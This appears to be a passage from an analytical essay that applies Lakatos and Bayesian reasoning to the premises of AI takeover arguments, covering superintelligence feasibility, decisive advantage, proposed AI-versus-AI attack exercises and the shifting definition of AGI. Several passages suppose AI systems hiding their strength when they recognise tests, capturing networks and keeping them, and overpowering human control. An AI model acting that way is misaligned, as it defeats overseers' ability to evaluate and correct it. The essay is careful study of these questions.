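Häggström's deadline removes most of this difficulty. H2 is false if superintelligence is still out of reach in 2100 after decades of unhampered research, and H1 is false if somebody builds one in 2060 without extreme luck. The phrase "within reach" leaves a little room for argument, since people might be able to build a superintelligence and decide not to.

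Even without a deadline, failure can count against the feasibility premise. Suppose that, if superintelligence is attainable, each year of unhampered research has a fixed chance h of producing it. After n years without success, Bayes's rule gives

odds after = odds before × (1 − h)^n.

Someone who starts in 2026 with even odds would end up in 2100, after 74 years of failure, with the following probabilities.

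| Yearly chance of success, if attainable | Probability that it is attainable, after failure to 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.04% |

A real yearly chance, h, would change over time, but the pattern would be much the same. A long failure to build superintelligence would count heavily against the view that it is coming soon, and hardly at all against the view that it could take a thousand years. The claim is untestable only if its defenders refuse to give a value for h or quietly lower it each time a predicted date passes.

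If the premise that superintelligence can be built means only that it is possible in principle, refuting it would take a theoretical result, such as one showing that physics limits thought to a level not far above the human one. Engineering failures wouldn't count against it, because a machine that nobody manages to build might still be possible.

### The test nobody should run

Letting a superintelligence try to overpower humanity would test the takeover premise directly. Success would confirm the premise, but too late for people to act on the result. If the attempt failed, a defender of the premise could say that a more capable system would have succeeded. People who are still in control can only have seen failed attempts or none at all, so their being in control is weak evidence either way. Kraus suspects in Lawfare that Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't conclusively settle whether AI would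 win, and the difficulty of testing the premise may be why.

Betting has a similar problem. A sceptic in the EA Forum discussion puts the chance that one being dominates all others within ten years below 0.001%, and offers to bet up to $10,000 on related questions. Winning such a bet would be worthless to a pessimist who expects to be dead or to have no use for money. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay now and get back a larger sum if the world carries on. In the exchange under Barnett and colleagues' essay, the sceptic works out the least he would accept at the end of 2034 for each dollar paid in 2026. He assumes that shares would grow by 7.5% a year in real terms and that he has a 75% chance of getting his money:

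1.075^9 / 0.75 ≈ 2.56 dollars.

Most of what he asks for compensates him for lost investment returns and for the risk that the other person won't pay, which he thinks is far more likely than extinction. The terms of the bet are therefore weak evidence of his view of takeover.

Indirect tests are more promising. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations from them, and the final catastrophe. They argue that researchers can study the intermediate steps without observing the catastrophe, as long as they state the limits of their evidence. Evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, an AI that can break into a network may not be able to keep control of it once the owners find out.

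Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula can organise a discussion but can't measure anything. It still shows that a useful test of the takeover premise must cover both quantities, and tests of AI alone measure only the first.

One such test would set AI attackers against an organisation defended by older AI, and record how the success rate changes as the attackers get further ahead. Suppose attackers one, two and three generations ahead succeed in 10%, 12% and 13% of exercises. Extra intelligence would then seem to help very little against a prepared opponent. Rates of 10%, 30% and 70% would be alarming, because they would suggest that it helps a lot. Neither result would be conclusive, because one organisation is far weaker than the whole world,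 and three generations may be a small step compared with the distance to superintelligence. The British tests on simulated networks already compare an older model with a newer one, but a full version of this test would also need defenders who fight back.

### Eight observations

The table lists observations that could count against each premise and against its critics. The last two columns give example responses, and "ad hoc" is used in Lakatos's sense.

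| Observation | Premise affected | How far belief should move | An honest response | An ad hoc response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities stay flat for ten years while computing power and research spending keep growing | Feasibility | A long way against "attainable soon", some way against "attainable", not at all against "possible in principle" | Lower the probability, and name another route and a later date | "The breakthrough is still coming", with no date |
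| AI does most AI research for five years, but progress doesn't speed up | Feasibility, and takeover by a single system | A long way against an intelligence explosion, a little against "attainable" | Drop the explosion and expect smaller leads | "That wasn't real research" |
| Mathematicians prove that no practical method can find a design far better than the brain | Feasibility | Nearly all the way against "attainable" | Show that real methods break one of the proof's assumptions | "A clever enough AI would get round it" |
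| AI matches the best people at work that needs judgement, then stops improving for many years | Feasibility | Some way against AI *far* beyond human ability | Say which fields still have room for improvement, and predict progress there | Call whatever AI has reached "superintelligence" |
| Clearly superhuman planners gain little against defended human organisations that use weaker AI | Takeover | A long way against a single system, some way against AI collectively, hardly at all against loss without a contest | Say how much stronger the attackers would have to be, and test that next | "The AI is hiding its strength", with no way to check |
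| Several countries automate nearly all work for decades, and voters still overrule AI systems when they want to | Takeover | A long way against loss without a contest | Explain what protected those countries, and predict where it will be missing | "The voters only think they are in control" |
| AI far outperforms the best people at most messy, open-ended work, including tasks that sceptics called out of reach | Feasibility (against sceptics) | A long way towards "attainable soon" | Concede those tasks and name the next one that AI will fail | "None of that needed real intelligence" |
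| AI repeatedly captures networks guarded by slightly weaker AI, and keeps them after the defenders find out | Takeover (against sceptics) | Some way towards a single system and AI collectively | Name the missing defence and repeat the exercise with it | "An exercise isn't the real world", whatever the exercise |

Bayes's rule can make the third column more precise. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds on the single-system reading, and the exercise then shows that superhuman planners gain little. She thinks this result is 20% likely if the reading is true and 80% likely if it is false. Her probability for the reading should then fall from 50% to 20%. She ought to write down the 20% and 80% estimates before the exercise.

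Some models do recognise tests and behave differently in them, so the suggestion that AI is hiding its strength isn't always ad hoc. It could be a respectable hypothesis if it led to new predictions, for instance that the planners would do much better after a little extra training or when they couldn't tell they were in an exercise. If those predictions also failed and the defender thought of another reason for the AI to hold back, she would be like Lakatos's astronomer asking for another satellite.

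Moving to another reading of the takeover premise can be honest too, but it should cost something. Suppose someone gives each of the three readings a 20% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one is true is

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%.

If evidence then rules out the single-system reading, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8^2 = 36%. These figures are only illustrative, and the readings aren't independent. But ruling out one of three possible routes to disaster should make a person less worried, unless they can explain what made the other two more likely.

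### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Sceptics can be just as hard to persuade. One reader of Häggström's post wrote that no argument could win them over without new evidence, but didn't say what evidence would. The sceptic who offered bets gave a more useful answer, a probability of 0.001%, but it is extreme. To get from there to even odds, he would need evidence about 100,000 times more likely if he is wrong than if he is right. Five independent successful exercises of the kind in the last row of the table would provide that, assuming each is ten times more likely if he is wrong. His figure covers only the next ten years, so he could still accept the takeover premise for a later, stronger AI.

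Narayanan and Kapoor set a better example by predicting that AI won't do much better than trained people at two specific tasks, forecasting and persuasion. Barnett and colleagues predict a long middle period in which AI can sometimes resist control and people can still correct it. Their prediction would be easier to test if they said roughly how long the period will last and what kind of failure during it would convince them that correction wasn't working.

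### Plateaus that say little about feasibility

The first observation in the table counts against feasibility only if nobody is holding AI back. Häggström's H2 contains the same condition, "if allowed to continue unhampered". In a comment below his post, he imagined AI researchers agreeing to postpone superintelligence until they knew how to make it safe, and said this might or might not happen. OpenAI's pause in training its latest models in September 2026 was a small step of this kind. If pauses spread, or a treaty limited developers' computing power, progress might plateau for decades for political reasons, even though superintelligence was attainable.

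Other plateaus are harder to interpret. If investors gave up because each improvement cost ten times as much as the last, that would count against "attainable", which depends on resources that people can get. A plateau caused by an unrelated financial crisis would hardly count. Published results might also level off because companies had stopped releasing their best models.

Defenders of the feasibility premise could excuse every missed date by blaming the latest pause or regulation. To prevent this, they can tie their forecasts to inputs as well as dates. For example, someone could predict that AI trained with a hundred times today's computing power will do a year-long research project without help. That forecast fails if developers use that much computing power and the AI still can't do the project, whatever the year, but it remains untested if a law stops anyone from using that much. A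 pause on only some kinds of training would provide another check, because unrestricted abilities should keep improving.

Legal limits could affect the evidence about takeover in the same way. Suppose governments kept advanced AI away from weapons, power grids and the open internet, and twenty years passed without an attempted takeover. That would be some evidence that the limits worked, but very little evidence of what the same systems could do without them.

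## Do proponents and critics treat the premises as core or as revisable?

An observation can count against a premise without changing anybody's mind. Three tests help to show whether people treat the capability premises as a hard core:

- *Need*: does the conclusion fail without the premise?
- *Revision*: when evidence went against the premise, did its holders change it or change something else?
- *Confidence*: do they give it a probability, or treat it as settled?

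One example of revision is the note Kokotajlo later added to his post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), admitting that its argument "made a big mistake". The note is the kind of public record of failure that Lakatos wanted defenders to keep.

| Reading | Need | Revision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Bostrom needed it in 2014. Cappelen and colleagues didn't in 2025, because many human-level AIs might be dangerous enough | Little evidence has gone against it. Rapaport answered the best-known impossibility argument in 2023 | Settled, even for the two critics Häggström discussed in 2017 |
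| Attainable | Bostrom needed it in 2014. Carlsmith needed only a less capable AI in 2021 | Holders changed the expected route. Yudkowsky doubted neural networks in 2008 and admitted in 2017 that AlphaGo had surprised him | Settled for Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 |
| Attainable soon | Carlsmith's estimate of 2021 needed a deadline, but his main arguments didn't | Holders changed the dates, as the AI Futures Project did in April 2026 | Carlsmith gave 65% in 2021, for AI short of superintelligence |
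| Single system | Bostrom's main scenario of 2014 needed it. Christiano's of 2019 didn't | Kokotajlo withdrew his argument of 2019. Yudkowsky and Soares kept theirs in 2025 | Settled for Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025, once a superintelligence exists |
| AI collectively | Karnofsky needed it in 2022. Bostrom's main scenario of 2014 didn't | No serious test yet. METR's report of August 2026 gave slight support | Carlsmith gave a related claim 40% in 2021 |
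| Loss without a contest | Kulveit and colleagues needed it in 2025. Karnofsky didn't in 2022 | No clear test yet. Low unemployment in spring 2026 fits it too | Critch gave 50% to an extreme version, according to Kulveit and colleagues in 2025 |

None of the six readings is needed by every version of the argument. "Attainable" comes closest to being treated as core, since its holders kept it when they changed their minds about the route to superintelligence. But learning that a different route worked gave them no reason to drop the premise. Only the claims about dates and about a single winner have met much contrary evidence, and most of their holders revised them.

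Giving a probability for a premise is weak evidence that a writer treats it as revisable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculations of dates and probabilities were very common. They think such figures make speculation seem objective. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money or institutions that AI depends on, and that most took steady growth in capability as given. If so, many academic writers treat something like the feasibility premise as core even while putting numbers on it.

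They collected their sample of papers in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where much of the debate has taken place, so it doesn't include Bostrom's book or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A paper on how to control powerful AI may also assume, for the sake of discussion, that such AI can be built. But the warning about numbers is a good one, because a probability that never changes is as well protected as a flat assertion, though Carlsmith did change his in 2022.

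### What survived when the sudden leap went

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) points out that Bostrom's book assumes a discontinuous jump in AI capability. That assumption supported the claims that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people couldn't make AI safe by trial and error, and that AI would hide its goals until it was strong enough to win. By 2019 Christiano and Grace were arguing without the jump, but they still thought that AI with the wrong goals could push human values aside.

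The AI researcher Rohin Shah explained, in a summary posted under the essay, how the argument could still hold despite this. A decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of the next one, but losing control to AI in general depends on how far AI is ahead of people, which can be very far even when the top AIs are equally capable.

The proponents who gave up the jump in capability ended up with a weaker conclusion, which is what we would hope to see if they were revising honestly. Adamczewski wrote that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm they described would count as an existential risk. If capability grows gradually, it also isn't obvious why people couldn't fix the early failures while AI was still weak. Shah answered that early failures might be hard to fix even when everyone could see them, and that a slightly faulty system might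 be too useful to give up. He still expected humanity to cope, but admitted that this was mostly general faith in people, since he had no specific account of how they would do it.

Other arguments of the time kept even less of Bostrom's argument. In these, the danger was that AI would help criminals or dictators, make war between great powers more likely, or wear away human values through competition. These arguments don't depend on superintelligence or on an AI with bad goals, and Adamczewski thought the harm would rarely be existential in scale. A person who moved from Bostrom's argument to one of these would still think AI deserves attention, but for different reasons, which looks suspicious. But one commenter doubted that many people had made that move, since people who mainly feared misuse surely existed in 2010 and perhaps the community had just started to count them as members.

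### Four ways to place the premises

The view that both premises are core fits Yudkowsky and Soares best. In 2025 they still held that somebody would build a superintelligence and that it would defeat humanity, although AI had arrived by a route Yudkowsky hadn't expected and no leading company had pulled far ahead of the others. The view doesn't fit the field as a whole, because too many people in it have given up one claim or the other.

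One answer is that the feasibility of superintelligence is core and decisive advantage is revisable, which matches the history Adamczewski describes. But the arguments of Carlsmith and of Cappelen and colleagues don't require superintelligence, so nearly everyone has kept only the vaguer claim that AI can become capable enough to threaten human control. A claim that broad is hard to refute until someone specifies how much capability would be enough.

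Carlsmith treats both premises as revisable estimates. If he lowered the probability of his first premise from 65% to 10% and left the others alone, his total would fall from about 5% to about 0.8%, and he wouldn't need to explain anything away. On this view, the argument has no hard core, at least where capability is concerned.

One version of the core claim is conditional. It holds that if anyone builds superintelligence, it could overpower us, and leaves open whether or when that will happen. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a version of this claim, that if true superintelligence is possible, it is a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons were when only one country had them. The second premise of Cappelen and colleagues is also conditional but stronger, that extremely powerful AI *will* destroy humanity.

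Lakatos's own views give some support to a conditional core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he probably agreed with Popper that nobody can predict the broad course of history. If so, no programme could predict the fate of capitalism, and the best it could offer would be a conditional theory. The encyclopedia's example is the economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that inequality is likely to grow under capitalism unless something unexpected happens or people decide to stop it. The same seems to apply to a theory about the fate of humanity under AI.

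But the conditional leaves out the chance that anyone will build a superintelligence, and how worried to be depends heavily on that chance. Suppose a person is 90% sure that a superintelligence could overpower us. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will build one this century, she should put the chance of facing one that could overpower us at 0.9%. If she thinks the chance is 80%, the figure is 72%. The word "true" is also a risk, because a defender can say that any AI that loses wasn't a true superintelligence.

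I think the field as a whole belongs in the second group, which has the vaguer core, and most of the field's careful writers belong in the third.

### Where the critics aim

Landgrebe and Smith, Newport, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the feasibility premise. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, there is no danger that machines will rule the world. Newport thinks companies can do real harm by pursuing superintelligence, whether or not they ever build it. Bareis and colleagues say the feared futures are impossible to prove or disprove, and they want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI fits into society now, including who owns the infrastructure. But showing that superintelligence is impossible would not refute Carlsmith's argument. To do that, a critic has to show that AI will stay well below the level of capability his argument requires.

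Other critics accept that AI could become very powerful but deny that this would bring a decisive advantage. Christiano doubts that one system will win, but he thinks people could still lose control slowly, so he still sees much of the risk. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, is more reassuring, saying in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that nobody can just drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that took decades to evolve. This is a good objection to a sudden takeover, but it is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which would begin with governments and armies fitting AI into those structures over time.

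Barnett and colleagues come close to accepting both premises but reject the abrupt change from harmless AI to unstoppable AI. They expect a long period of faults that people can notice and correct. Kasirzadeh also thinks catastrophe doesn't require an abrupt event, but she reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that small harms could pile up until society collapses. They disagree about whether people would repair the damage faster than it accumulates, and neither capability premise settles that.

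Narayanan and Kapoor also belong partly in this group. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, they argue that artificial general intelligence is not a clear or actionable threshold. That could be true even if AI eventually became far more capable than humans.

Some critics dispute neither premise, but argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues examine this argument alongside the one about checkpoints. The distraction argument may be good advice about where to focus attention, but it isn't evidence of what AI could or couldn't do.

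### Does the changing meaning of "AGI" show degeneration?

In *The AGI Mirage*, Longmire applies Lakatos directly to the debate about AGI. LessWrong automatically rejected the post in 2026 under its rule against text that relies on language models, which Longmire admits to using for drafting. The rejection doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but the argument hasn't passed any review either.

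Longmire traces four stages:

1. Before 2020, AGI meant human-level ability across intellectual work, and the usual yardstick was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.
2. Language models then passed informal versions of the test, and researchers at Google DeepMind proposed graded "levels of AGI" in 2023.
3. In 2024 models solved the existing benchmarks but often failed in business, and OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
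4. In 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, using a definition that leaves out autonomy, agency and a body.

Longmire counts the 2023 levels as progressive because they predicted measurable improvement, and the later changes as degenerating because each narrowed the definition to fit existing systems.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus agrees about the last stage, saying that the claim by Chen and colleagues depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. The account of the earlier stages is weaker. OpenAI published its definition in its 2018 charter, so it can't have been a response to the disappointments of 2024. Several of the changes also made the standard harder to meet, as when researchers decided that the Turing test was too easy or replaced a solved benchmark with a tougher one.

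The definitions also come from different people. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) lists definitions in use at the same time that range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Lakatos's test applies to successive versions of one theory, but disagreement among people who never shared a definition can look like repeated changes to a single theory.

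Longmire offers a rival theory, that general intelligence needs a kind of direct contact with reality that current AI lacks, and credits it with five successful predictions. But the studies that supposedly confirm them appeared between 2021 and 2025. Unless Longmire published the predictions first, the theory was fitted to results that were already known. One of the predictions also looks much weaker now. Longmire took very low scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, as a sign that imitation reaches a plateau, and gave AI agents a 20–25% chance of a genuine surprise within two years. AI's rapid gains in 2026 on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, are hard to reconcile with a plateau.

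Even if Longmire is right about AGI, the argument doesn't carry over easily to superintelligence. Bostrom's definition has stayed the same since 2014. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, reports that the *Nature* commentary sets superintelligence aside as the wrong standard for AGI. Lowering the bar for AGI therefore doesn't bring superintelligence any closer. The definition could still change, because nobody has said how far a machine must surpass us to "greatly" exceed us. If companies began calling a system superintelligent for beating people at mathematics and programming, Longmire's complaint would apply to them.

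### How well does Lakatos fit?

No peer-reviewed study seems to apply Lakatos to AI risk. The nearest application is *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which treats modelling the brain with artificial neural networks as a Lakatosian programme. Nobody can repeatedly compare a superintelligence with humanity, as neuroscientists can compare a network with a brain. A preprint, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), is closer in subject. It builds on a series of posts by Nora Ammann and proposes rules for the field, including that researchers register their predictions in advance. Doing so would make the revision test much easier to apply.

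Lakatos's framework is difficult to apply here, first because it assumes that a research programme has one core. Proponents of the AI risk argument share a worry about catastrophe and much of their vocabulary, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about most of what would happen before it. Proponents may be better described as belonging to several small programmes with overlapping members.

The capability premises also cover fewer cases than laws of nature do. Newton's laws apply to every planet and comet, so an astronomer who fails to explain one orbit with them can try another. Whether humans can build a superintelligence is a question about a single achievement, and there may be only one test of whether it could overpower them.

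Lakatos also doesn't say when to give up a research programme. *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009) applies his ideas to string theory, which, like the AI risk argument, is hard to test. It concludes that one could defend either abandoning a programme or sticking to it as rational under his rules. Proponents and critics of the AI risk argument can therefore both cite him.

A Bayesian can explain much of the same behaviour without a hard core. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure of a central claim C and 50% sure of an independent assumption B, and that her prediction comes true only if both are true. If the prediction fails, then

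P(C after failure) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 90%,

while her confidence in B falls from 50% to about 5%. She blames the assumption almost entirely, as Lakatos said scientists do, but she never decided to protect the claim. It was simply the one she had better reasons for.

However, she can't keep doing this forever. If she replaces B with an equally uncertain assumption and the next prediction fails too, her confidence in C falls to 83%. After five failures, it is down to 37%. Bayes's rule lowers her confidence a little with each failure, which Lakatos's negative heuristic does not. His approach is still useful for choosing which assumption to try next and judging whether the new one was worth testing in its own right, which Bayes's rule doesn't cover.
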